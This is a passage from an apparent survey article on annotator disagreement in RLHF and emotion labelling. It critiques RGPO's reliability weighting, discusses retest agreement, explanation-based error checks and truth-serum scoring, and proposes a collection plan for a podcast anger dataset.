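As printed, the formula gives an evenly split pair more than half the weight of a unanimous one. Huang and colleagues say in an appendix that they normalise the weights to between 0 and 1, which makes a large difference. The table shows both versions for four equally reliable annotators, assuming that normalising sets the lowest possible weight to 0 and the highest to 1.

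| Votes | Consistency | Weight as printed | Weight after normalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 0 | 1 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 3 to 1 | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| 2 to 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on helpfulness labels for 10,461 pairs from MultiPref, which had 227 annotators, and 11,824 pairs from HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2 does not identify its annotators, so the researchers treated everyone listed first for a pair as one annotator, everyone listed second as another, and so on up to six. Each position could combine many people, in which case its error matrix would not describe any one person's errors. Huang and colleagues defend the approach on the grounds that the six positions show different scoring patterns. But some pairs have more annotators than others, so the later positions may differ only because they cover different pairs.

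They trained two language models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using DPO and two related methods, SimPO and IPO. The table gives some of the results without and with RGPO. Each figure is the percentage of prompts on which an AI judge preferred the trained model's response to one from an older version of GPT-4. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are corrected for response length.

| Training | Llama, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
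|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 36.9 | 49.1 | 74.4 |
| DPO, MultiPref | 35.6 → 38.3 | 43.7 → 46.6 | 50.8 → 52.0 | 78.2 → 77.1 |
| SimPO, MultiPref | 60.5 → 63.3 | 36.1 → 37.6 | 73.1 → 80.1 | 82.8 → 85.2 |
| DPO, HelpSteer2 | 28.8 → 31.8 | 35.0 → 36.7 | 44.3 → 46.4 | 74.8 → 76.9 |
| SimPO, HelpSteer2 | 28.6 → 40.3 | 6.1 → 26.1 | 31.0 → 38.5 | 56.7 → 64.9 |

RGPO raised 32 of the 36 scores in the full results, 15 of them significantly. Ten of those 15 were for SimPO, which did very badly on HelpSteer2. RGPO improved SimPO's HelpSteer2 results, but three of the four scores in the table are still below the untrained model's.

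Most of the benefit seems to come from the estimated labels. For Llama trained with DPO on MultiPref, using the labels without the weights gave 45.4 on Arena-Hard, and using the weights without the labels gave 42.5, below plain DPO. However, the estimated labels also leave 19% fewer pairs for training, because 29% of MultiPref pairs are ties under the Dawid-Skene model, compared with 12% when every annotator counts equally. The smaller dataset probably explains why training was also about 19% faster.

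Dropping contested pairs could therefore account for much of the improvement, whether or not the model identifies reliable people. Huang and colleagues tried one alternative filter, which removed annotations from people who said they were guessing or not confident, and reached 45.2 on Arena-Hard. But this removed only 4% of the annotations. A fairer comparison would have dropped as many pairs as RGPO does, starting with the closest votes. Changing λ also moved the Arena-Hard score between 44.3 and 46.6 with no clear trend, so gains of two or three points are not very reliable.

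### What happens to a dissenting vote

Huang and colleagues describe the latent preference as a way of combining conflicting annotations into a coherent signal, "not intended to force a single objectively correct answer". But their equations keep the shared-truth assumption, so an annotator who sincerely prefers the other response gets a lower reliability estimate, just as if they had misread it.

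Allowing ties does not avoid this, because the model still has no label for a pair on which people differ. If the true label is a tie, everyone should have found the two responses equally good, so the model counts people with strong and opposite preferences as all mistaken.

In two of the RGPO paper's examples, annotators split evenly between the responses. One prompt asks for good ways to keep food warm. Two annotators preferred each response, and RGPO chose A as the winner. The other asks for a story about a battle between two duchies. The vote was again two to two, with a fifth annotator calling a tie, and RGPO chose B. Both pairs should get low weights, which is an improvement over ordinary DPO, where a three-to-two vote is treated like a unanimous one. However, a low weight only reduces how much the system learns from a pair, so the system still doesn't learn that both responses have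 supporters.

Weighting votes by reliability can also hide disagreement. Suppose three annotators with a reliability of 0.8 prefer A and two with a reliability of 0.4 prefer B. The weighted share for A is 2.4/3.2, or 75%, so this pair gets the same weight as one with a three-to-one vote among equally reliable annotators. If the two dissenters have low reliability because they often disagreed with the others in the past, that disagreement reduces the weight of their votes here.

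Huang and colleagues claim that annotators who happen to get many ambiguous pairs "will not be unfairly penalized". A Dawid-Skene model cannot guarantee this because it does not account for how difficult each pair is to label.

The benchmarks also would not show whether RGPO had served a minority badly. Zhang and colleagues found that an AI judge using the Arena-Hard instructions picked a winner on 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs that divided annotators, about as often as on the pairs where they agreed (73.1%). The method estimates a single winner and trains towards it, though the statement about not forcing one correct answer may describe what Huang and colleagues intend.

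### Choices that may not express a preference

So far the alternative to error has been a sincere preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many responses express neither. They draw on decades of survey research in which people gave opinions they did not hold, or formed them on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind. They distinguish four kinds of response:

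- A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone with no preference.
- A *constructed preference* is one that the person forms while answering, and that changes with the wording or context.
- A *measurement artifact* comes from a problem with the task, such as a confusing question.
- A *genuine preference* reflects the person's values or tastes, though it may not be fully settled.

Ghafouri and colleagues draw their evidence from PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets with ratings from 0 to 100. In PRISM, the same person's ratings of near-identical items differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 cases. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, one person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 for harm, and a reworded version at 0. These are extreme cases, and 71% of the paired ratings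 on prompts that the researchers considered equivalent were within 15 points of each other.

The researchers examined 44 of the PRISM inconsistencies, all involving identical text, and classified 25 (57%) as non-attitudes and only one as a genuine preference. This does not mean that 57% of all preference labels reflect no real preference, because the researchers selected these cases for being inconsistent. They also counted every inconsistency about generic text, such as a greeting, as a non-attitude, so this rule partly produces the link they report between generic content and non-attitudes.

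Annotators' inconsistency can affect the final labels. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases judgements towards leniency. The scale itself could explain some of this link, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing inconsistent annotators might also remove a group with lenient opinions. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves reward models.

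In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked fifty people to choose between AI responses and then explain their choices. In 200 cases, Wu secretly swapped the chosen response for the rejected one before asking for the explanation. People failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and some praised features that only the rejected response had. This does not show that the original choices were arbitrary, because people saw only one response when explaining their choice and may have forgotten the other, and some of their explanations still matched the response they had actually chosen.

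Wu also found that unstable labels are hard to notice later. Randomly reversing 10% of the labels in a training set lowered a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing between a sixth and a third of the labels halved the average reward gap between preferred and rejected responses. Reversing labels on the closest pairs, where real annotators are probably least sure, did much more damage than reversing the same number on clear pairs.

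An annotator parameter such as β cannot distinguish someone with no preference, someone swayed by the wording and someone with a firm but unusual ranking, because all three can have a β near 0. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that they need different treatment, for example excluding the first, improving the question for the second and preserving the views of the third. Repeated ratings, which the next section covers, can help tell them apart.

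### Keeping several reward functions

If annotators' preferences are stable but different, a model can give each opinion group its own rewards. In the earlier example, the model would recover a reward difference of 2 for one group and −2 for the other. It could also represent people who agree on some pairs and disagree on others, which β cannot.

The groups are hard to identify. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) studies when the combined comparisons of two types of user determine both sets of scores. Comparisons of a single pair are not enough, since countless combinations of group sizes and rewards fit a 57.6% share. Comparisons among many responses narrow the possibilities, but *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) cites a proof by Zhao and Xia that different mixtures can still produce identical comparisons. Knowing which choices came from the same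 person helps if each person makes enough of them. Other models predict rewards from information about each annotator instead of using groups.

*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses human comparisons of short clips of simulated robots, not language. Its model has four reward functions, called experts, and a gate that sets the mix for each clip. On six walking and running tasks with labels from 100 annotators, robots trained with it scored 84.3 on average, compared with 77.4 for the same model with one expert.

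Yuan and colleagues then varied the number of annotators from 10 to 100 while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. With 10 annotators, the two models scored about the same. As the pool grew, the single-expert model's score fell sharply while PrefMoE's hardly changed. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the experts account for annotators' different criteria.

The design does not support that reading very well, because the gate takes the clip as input but not the annotator. If two people disagree about the same pair of clips, PrefMoE makes the same prediction for both. In the 60–40 example, it would predict that everyone chooses A 57.6% of the time. Its experts may instead capture criteria that matter for different movements, such as balance in one clip and speed in another. PrefMoE also withstood random errors better, keeping 88% of its score when Yuan and colleagues reversed an extra 30%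 of the labels, while the single-expert model kept 74%. Random reversals add no new opinions, so at least part of PrefMoE's advantage does not come from representing different people.

Zhang and colleagues took a simpler approach, predicting a mean and a variance for each response's reward. On MultiPref, this was as accurate as an ordinary reward model at predicting choices and better at finding divisive pairs. It ranked a strongly divisive pair above another pair 62% of the time, compared with 46% for the ordinary model. The success is modest, and the variance shows that people differ but not who prefers what.

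A system that gives everyone the same response has to combine different people's rewards. Liu and colleagues ask whether the target should be the average reward, one group's reward, each person's own, or a compromise that is robust across groups. More data about annotators' reliability would not settle that question.

### Where there is something to be right about

Some preferences depend partly on facts. If one response gives the wrong boiling point of water, an annotator who prefers it for its accuracy has made a mistake. An annotator can't make that kind of mistake about whether a reply should be brief, warm or blunt. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, place labelling tasks on a scale from observable facts, such as how often a name appears in a document, to judgements that draw on people's own beliefs and experience. Disagreement about the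 facts is noise, while disagreement about the judgements is part of what the researcher wants to measure, although annotators can be careless with either.

Aroyo and Welty's point that detailed guidelines can produce agreement without improving the labels also applies to preference labels. Kraus and Kroll describe a study of television violence in which the researchers worked hard to reach agreement and ended up putting *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

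Even factual questions can have more than one good answer. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, give the example of the year of Malaysia's independence. It is 1957 if the question means Malaya and 1963 if it means the formation of Malaysia, which included Sabah and Sarawak. They asked three Malaysians to judge each of three responses to 107 prompts, and on 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted at least two responses. This is weaker evidence of shared local viewpoints than it seems, because participants accepted 65% of all responses, and accepting responses at random at that rate would have produced the same result on about 80% of prompts. The 79% figure does show that asking for a single winner can leave out many other acceptable responses.

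The purpose of the labels matters as well as their subject. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes annotators who apply the developer's judgement to new cases, those who provide evidence about facts or public opinion, and those who have authority to decide as representatives of the public. OpenAI's InstructGPT project used annotators in the first way, selecting them partly for agreement with its researchers. Coyne considers agreement a suitable check when annotators apply the developer's standard or report facts, but not when they provide evidence about public opinion or have authority to decide. This suggests that a reliability model is defensible in the first two of these cases.

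| Question for annotators | What makes an answer right | Use of a reliability model |
|---|---|---|
| Does the response contain a factual error? | The facts | Defensible, with some expert checks |
| Does it break the developer's rule? | The developer's reading of the rule | Defensible if the developer labels some items |
| Would most users find it offensive? | What most users think | Defensible for predicting the majority, but not for measuring how opinion divides |
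| Which response do you prefer? | Nothing beyond the annotator's own view | Only to detect careless answers |

Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate questions and handling each differently. Huang and colleagues used overall helpfulness labels, which cannot be separated this way. If an annotator chooses a friendly response with a false date over a curt but accurate one, the label does not show whether they missed the error or cared more about tone. A separate question about accuracy would distinguish the two, and a Dawid-Skene model could then correct the missed error without overriding the annotator's preference about tone.

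## Observations that tell error from disagreement

The votes on one podcast clip could not show whether the dissenters were wrong, and the problem remains when annotators label many clips once each. On one account, annotators miss a clip's true label with probability *e*, independently of one another. On the other, they make no mistakes, but their tastes independently depart from the majority's with the same probability. If *m* of a clip's *n* annotators depart from its main label (the true label on the first account, the majority taste on the second), both accounts give their responses the same probability:

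*e*ᵐ(1 − *e*)ⁿ⁻ᵐ

Mistakes and minority tastes explain the labels on every clip equally well, so adding clips or annotators cannot favour either account. A mixture of the two fits just as well. If people make mistakes at rate *a* and have minority tastes at rate *b*, they depart from the main label at rate *a* + *b* − 2*ab*, because a mistake can turn a minority taste back into the majority's answer. A rate of 18% could come from mistakes alone, tastes alone, or 10% of each. A full Dawid-Skene model has the same problem, since an entry in an annotator's error matrix could equally be the probability that the annotator sincerely sees such items differently.

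Assuming that each item has one true label, as Dawid-Skene does, settles whether an unusual label is an error or a disagreement by ruling out differences in taste. Agreement between annotators that the model doesn't explain can also help if groups of annotators share tastes, but shared misunderstandings produce it too. Otherwise, the project has to collect a new kind of observation.

In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) borrow a formulation from survey research. Annotator *j*'s own truth about item *i* is μ*ᵢ* + δ*ᵢⱼ*, where μ*ᵢ* is a value everyone shares and δ*ᵢⱼ* is a lasting personal difference. Each response adds a momentary error. With one response per person and item, the personal difference and the momentary error are observed only as a sum.

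### Asking the same person twice

A lasting opinion should produce the same answer again, while a slip usually won't. Suppose annotators label some clips twice and misreport their own opinion 10% of the time, independently on each occasion. Their two answers match if both are right or both are wrong, so retest agreement is

*R* = 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82

Now take two people whose underlying opinions agree on a share *q* of clips. Where their opinions agree, their answers match 82% of the time. Where their opinions differ, their answers match only if exactly one of them slips, which happens 18% of the time. Their observed agreement *A* is therefore *qR* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *R*), and if *A* is 0.60,

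*q* = (*A* − (1 − *R*)) / (2*R* − 1) = (0.60 − 0.18) / 0.64 ≈ 0.66

Two people disagree on 40% of clips. Without slips, they would still disagree on about 34%, so slips account for only 6 of the 40 percentage points. If everyone had the same true label for each clip and differed only through slips, two people would agree 82% of the time, as often as one person agrees with themselves.

Asking annotators to label the same item twice separates what Xu and Jurgens call systematic variation from random variation, but a systematic difference can still be a mistake. An annotator who has misunderstood "neutral" will misuse it both times, and a spammer who always answers "angry" will have perfect retest agreement.

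Labelling habits also persist. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) compares annotators who could choose several emotions per item, and finds that some habitually choose more than others. If one person's labels nearly always include another's and add a few, the two may differ in how much evidence they need before choosing a label. In *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), people's departures from the consensus on emotional scenarios had a correlation of 0.66 between two halves of their ratings, which a habit could produce but random slips could not.

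### Memory and changes of feeling

The calculation assumes that annotators don't remember their first answer when they label a clip again, and that their opinion hasn't changed. The table shows what happens when one of these assumptions fails. In every row, the real error rate is 10% and two annotators agree on 60% of clips in the same session.

| Between the two sessions | Retest agreement | Estimated error rate | Estimated agreement of opinion |
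|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators forget their answers and keep their opinions | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.66 |
| They remember and repeat half their answers | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Their feelings change on 10% of clips | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.70 |

When annotators repeat earlier answers from memory, they look more accurate and more divided than they are. Real changes in their feelings between labelings have the opposite effect, so the two can cancel out. For example, if feelings changed on 10% of clips and annotators repeated about a quarter of their answers from memory, retest agreement would return to 0.82, its value without either effect.

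A third session can help tell changes in feeling from slips, because only the changes accumulate. Suppose that with slips alone, a person's answers would match 82% of the time between any two sessions. If feelings also change on 10% of clips in each interval, the first and second answers match 76% of the time, and the first and third 70%. But fading memory of earlier answers also lowers agreement over time, so the first interval has to be long enough for people to forget them.

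Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported how well annotators agreed with themselves. Most that gave an interval had repeated the items in the same session, where annotators' memory of their earlier answers is a serious problem. One of the 56 tested intervals of a week, two weeks and a month on matching words with their translations, and consistency fell steadily as the interval grew. People's views on translation probably don't change much in a month, so fading memory is the likelier explanation.

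When people rate the same items twice and the average shifts in one direction, this suggests a change in their feelings or in how they use the scale, because independent slips should largely cancel in an average. In *The Fate of Emotional Memories Over a Week*, people rated unpleasant pictures as less unpleasant when they saw them again. *The role of sleep and wakefulness in the recognition of emotional pictures* reports a similar shift for negative pictures and none for neutral ones.

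Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri (2024), in *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, had 62 people rate how much they liked 330 voice recordings, twice, at most two weeks apart. They argue convincingly that nobody could remember so many ratings. They also argue that little would change between sessions, but their evidence is that people's scores on questionnaires about musical skill and receptivity are stable, and liking for a particular voice might not be.

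In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored texts for subjectivity. Their new scores correlated with each other at 0.68, more strongly than either annotator's new scores correlated with their own first scores. That should not happen if opinions are stable and errors are equally common both times. The annotators may have come to understand the scale in the same way. The sample also deliberately included texts whose first scores were more than 50 points apart, which probably made those first scores unusually unreliable.

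### Retest results for subjective labels

Abercrombie and colleagues also ran their own retest. Sixteen online workers labelled 50 texts for each of four tasks, then labelled them again two weeks later. The table compares their results with those of *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* and *XPASS-Vis* (Hayashi, Takahara and colleagues, 2026). In *XPASS-Vis*, 129 people rated the beauty of artworks, fashion photographs and landscape videos. Percentages are rates of identical answers, and the other figures are correlations or similar measures.

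| Judgement | Same person twice | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a text is offensive | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Sentiment of a text | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Whether a phrase refers to something | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| Gender of a face | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Dominance of a face | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| Beauty of an artwork | 0.57 | 0.24 |

For the offensiveness labels, the formula gives an error rate of 15% and an underlying agreement of about 88%. Most of the disagreement on this seemingly subjective task could therefore come from annotators being inconsistent. But Abercrombie and colleagues chose texts that earlier annotators had disagreed on, so the figures may not hold for ordinary texts. In *ToxiFrench* (2025), one annotator relabelled 500 comments for toxicity and gave the same answer 97% to 98% of the time, while a second annotator agreed with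 the first on 90%. If the second was equally consistent, inconsistency explains only part of the disagreement between them.

The equivalent formula for correlations divides the agreement between people by the retest figure. This gives 0.91 for gender, 0.60 for dominance and 0.42 for artworks. The artworks figure is slightly too low because the measure of agreement between annotators is also lowered by differences in their average ratings. People share a standard for gender much more than for beauty.

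Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, used repeated ratings to separate taste from error. Women rated 100 abstract artworks and 100 male faces twice, a week apart. Among those who rated by their own taste, lasting individual preferences for particular artworks made up 46% of the variance, shared preferences 16%, and error 23%. A single session could not have separated the 46% from the 23%. Another 13% came from some people giving higher ratings throughout, which could be taste or response style. Private taste makes up 74% of all taste in artworks if that 13% is response style and 79% if it is taste. For faces, the figures are 36% and 44%.

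These methods describe a whole dataset better than a single item. Abercrombie and colleagues proposed that an item is subjective if annotators repeat their own earlier labels but disagree with each other, and ambiguous or difficult if they are also inconsistent with their own labels. Two experts then read and categorized the items. They agreed poorly with each other (kappa was between 0.02 and 0.47, depending on the task), and their categories did not predict the items' patterns of agreement.

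### Explanations and the VariErr study

An annotator's reason for a label can reveal a misreading that the label alone would not. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *VariErr NLI* on 500 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, which has 100 labels per pair. Four annotators gave each pair new labels for whether the second sentence followed from the first. They could choose more than one label and wrote a one-sentence reason for each, 1,933 in total.

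At least a month later, the same four people read all the reasons given for each pair, including their own, with names removed, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. A label counts as an error if everyone who had chosen it now rejected their own reason.

Annotators still accepted 89% of their own reasons, and at least two of the other three annotators accepted 83%. When each label is counted once per sentence pair, 129 of the 878 labels were errors. The other 749 amount to 1.5 labels per pair, so much of the variation remained. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.35 at first. It rose to 0.50 without the labels that their own annotators had rejected, and to 0.69 with only the labels that the other annotators accepted. Part of the second increase is automatic, because removing labels that other annotators reject also removes disagreement.

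The study also shows that vote counts identify errors poorly. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the labels by how few of the four annotators had chosen them. Only 42 of the 100 most suspicious labels were errors, and somebody could still defend the other 58 a month later. Ranking by ChaosNLI's 100 votes found 35 errors, and ranking by how often the other annotators accepted the reasons given for each label found 47.

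In one item, the first sentence says that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the second says that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator labeled this a contradiction because the text says 5 or 6 cents, not $5. Two others accepted that reason, but the annotator who gave it later rejected it, which makes the label an error under the rule. The label is in fact wrong, because a lowest price doesn't set a maximum. But the rule would also count the label as an error if the annotator had been right at first and had given in after reading the other reasons.

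Chew and colleagues reanalysed these judgements and concluded that the task is closer to individual truths than to one shared truth. They found that annotators differed in how strictly they judged reasons (a standard deviation of 1.08 in log-odds), that reasons were easier to accept for some items than others (0.97), and that certain annotators tended to accept each other's reasons (0.48). These results only weakly support their conclusion. Strictness is not a view about what the sentences mean, and the differences between items are nearly as large. The 16 combinations of author and judge also include each person judging their own reasons, so annotators favouring their own reasons could produce part of the last pattern. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that shared training or shortcuts could also produce it, and that the components are hard to separate with few annotators and repeats.

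Annotators' reasons for their labels are most useful when others can check them against the item. A reason like "The voice made me sad" is almost impossible to reject. Wu also secretly swapped the AI responses people had chosen and found that people can defend answers they never gave. Letting judges disagree without alleging a mistake helps too. In *ToxiREX*, annotators could mark a difference as subjective, which usually meant that they read the comment differently but recognised the other reading as valid.

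### Control items, attention checks and response times

A control item has an answer that no attentive person should miss. Wongpithayadisai, Chaksangchaichot and colleagues (2025), in *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus*, used several checks on annotators of acted Thai speech. Applicants had to identify an animal from a noise inserted at a random point in a tutorial and label at least five of ten sample clips correctly, and 984 of 1,759 passed. Every set of ten clips they then labeled included one repeat and two clips whose emotion the directors considered obvious. The project discarded the labels of anyone who failed to score above 50% on both the obvious clips and the repeats.

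Over six rounds of work, 143 of 1,064 annotators failed at least one of the two checks, counting each annotator once per round. Of these, 48 failed both checks, 40 failed only the repeats, and 55 failed only the obvious clips. The 55 are the hardest to interpret because their answers were fairly consistent but differed from the directors'. They may have misunderstood the labels, or they may hear emotion differently from people who teach or study drama. Checking against the directors' labels is suitable when annotators label the intended emotion, but if they were labeling the emotion a clip evoked in them, the same check would remove people for what they felt.

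Checking only a few repeated items can also flag careful annotators. An annotator who stops after one set sees only one repeated item and must answer it the same way both times to pass. Someone whose answers match 82% of the time would fail 18% of the time.

For subjective tasks, a factual question about the item, such as what the speaker was talking about, is a safer check. It tests whether annotators listened to the clip but doesn't prescribe what they should hear in the voice. It cannot show that they used the emotion labels as intended, or that they paid attention to the other clips. Performance on items with known answers carries over to other items to some extent. Israelashvili (2026), in *Stable Across Time and Targets?*, scored people on how closely their judgements of others' emotions matched what those others reported feeling. Scores on two different sets of videos, about 17 days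 apart, correlated at 0.69. The correlation fell to 0.49 after adjusting for how intense people's ratings were, so response style may explain part of the stability.

Response times are weaker evidence. Hayashi and colleagues discarded responses that took under 10 seconds for a picture or 30 seconds for a one-minute video, limits they had set by doing the task themselves. They excluded 16 of 145 people for answering too fast too often, giving nearly constant ratings, or contradicting themselves unusually often. Someone who answers before they could have watched the video is being careless, but someone who quickly answers an obvious item is not. Response times also make a careless person look diligent if they leave the page open. Nearly constant ratings may come from someone who feels little when looking at fashion photographs.

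### Asking what others would say

The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, rewards honest answers that nobody can check. As *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) explains, respondents give their own answer and also predict how everyone's answers will divide. Each answer then earns an *information score*:

log(share of people who gave it / average predicted share)

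An answer's score is the log of the share of respondents who chose it divided by the geometric mean of their predictions for that share. Suppose 40% of listeners call a clip neutral, but the average prediction was 25%. "Neutral" scores log(0.40/0.25), or 0.47. If the other 60% call it angry and the average prediction was 75%, "angry" scores −0.22. The minority answer scores higher because it was more common than people expected. Respondents also receive a second score for the accuracy of their predictions.

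This method rewards honesty if people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who hears a neutral voice will then expect "neutral" to be more common than others predict, so the honest answer has the best expected score. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which adapts the method to language models, notes that the scores sum to zero if both parts have equal weight. A project could therefore pay them as bonuses without raising its total cost.

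The method encourages people to report what they heard, but it doesn't correct the answers of people who misheard. It needs many respondents and assumes that they all start with the same beliefs about how opinions are divided. This assumption may not hold when groups with different opinions have had different experiences of one another.

Even without payments, annotators' predictions of others' answers can help interpret a dissenting answer. A listener who answers "neutral" but predicts that 80% will say "angry" has probably noticed what the others heard. One who expects everyone to say "neutral" may have missed something, or may not realise how unusual their perception is. Leder and colleagues asked half their participants to rate as other people would. The average ratings from the two halves correlated at 0.98 for faces but only 0.64 for abstract art, so predictions may be least useful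 where tastes differ most.

### A collection plan for one emotion dataset

Suppose 60 annotators label 2,000 podcast clips in three sessions, two weeks apart. They answer the question "Does the speaker sound angry to you?", which makes clear that the label is about perceived emotion.

1. In the first session, everyone labels the same 100 clips. Ten people label each of the other 1,900, spread over all three sessions. This makes 25,000 labels, or about 417 per person.
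2. In the second and third sessions, each person relabels the same 40 of the 100 common clips, mixed in with new ones. This adds 4,800 labels, or 19%. The standard error of retest agreement is about one percentage point for the whole group but six for one person, which is too imprecise to justify excluding anyone.
3. After about one clip in 20, annotators answer a factual question about what the speaker said. The project excludes people who repeatedly fail these questions, whatever their anger labels.
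4. On 20 common clips that they will not relabel, annotators write a reason and predict how many of 100 listeners would say "angry". They judge one another's reasons at least a month later, without names. Keeping these clips separate matters because writing a reason makes an answer easier to remember.

The table shows which model each result on the common clips would justify.

| Result | Model |
|---|---|
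| Same person 82%, two people about 80% | Dawid-Skene, with one true label per clip |
| Same person 82%, two people 60%, with extra agreement inside certain sets of people | One true label per group |
| Same person 82%, two people 60%, with no such sets | Label distribution, or separate predictions for each annotator |
| Same person 82%, two people 60%, and some people's "angry" clips nearly all included in others' | One scale of anger with personal thresholds |
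| Same person 62%, two people 60% | None until the reasons and factual questions show whether the clips are unclear or the annotators careless |
| Same person 76% after two weeks and 70% after four | A separate label distribution for each session, if memory is an unlikely cause |

The fourth result could still arise because people hear different things. The first would justify a single label for how a clip sounds, but not for what the speaker felt.

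Averages over all 100 clips can also hide a mix of clips where people disagree and clips where they make errors. About 24 people relabel each common clip, so the project can repeat the calculation for the clips with close votes. If only those clips show a large gap between self-agreement and agreement with others, the project can keep their label distributions, and Dawid-Skene labels may be adequate for the rest.
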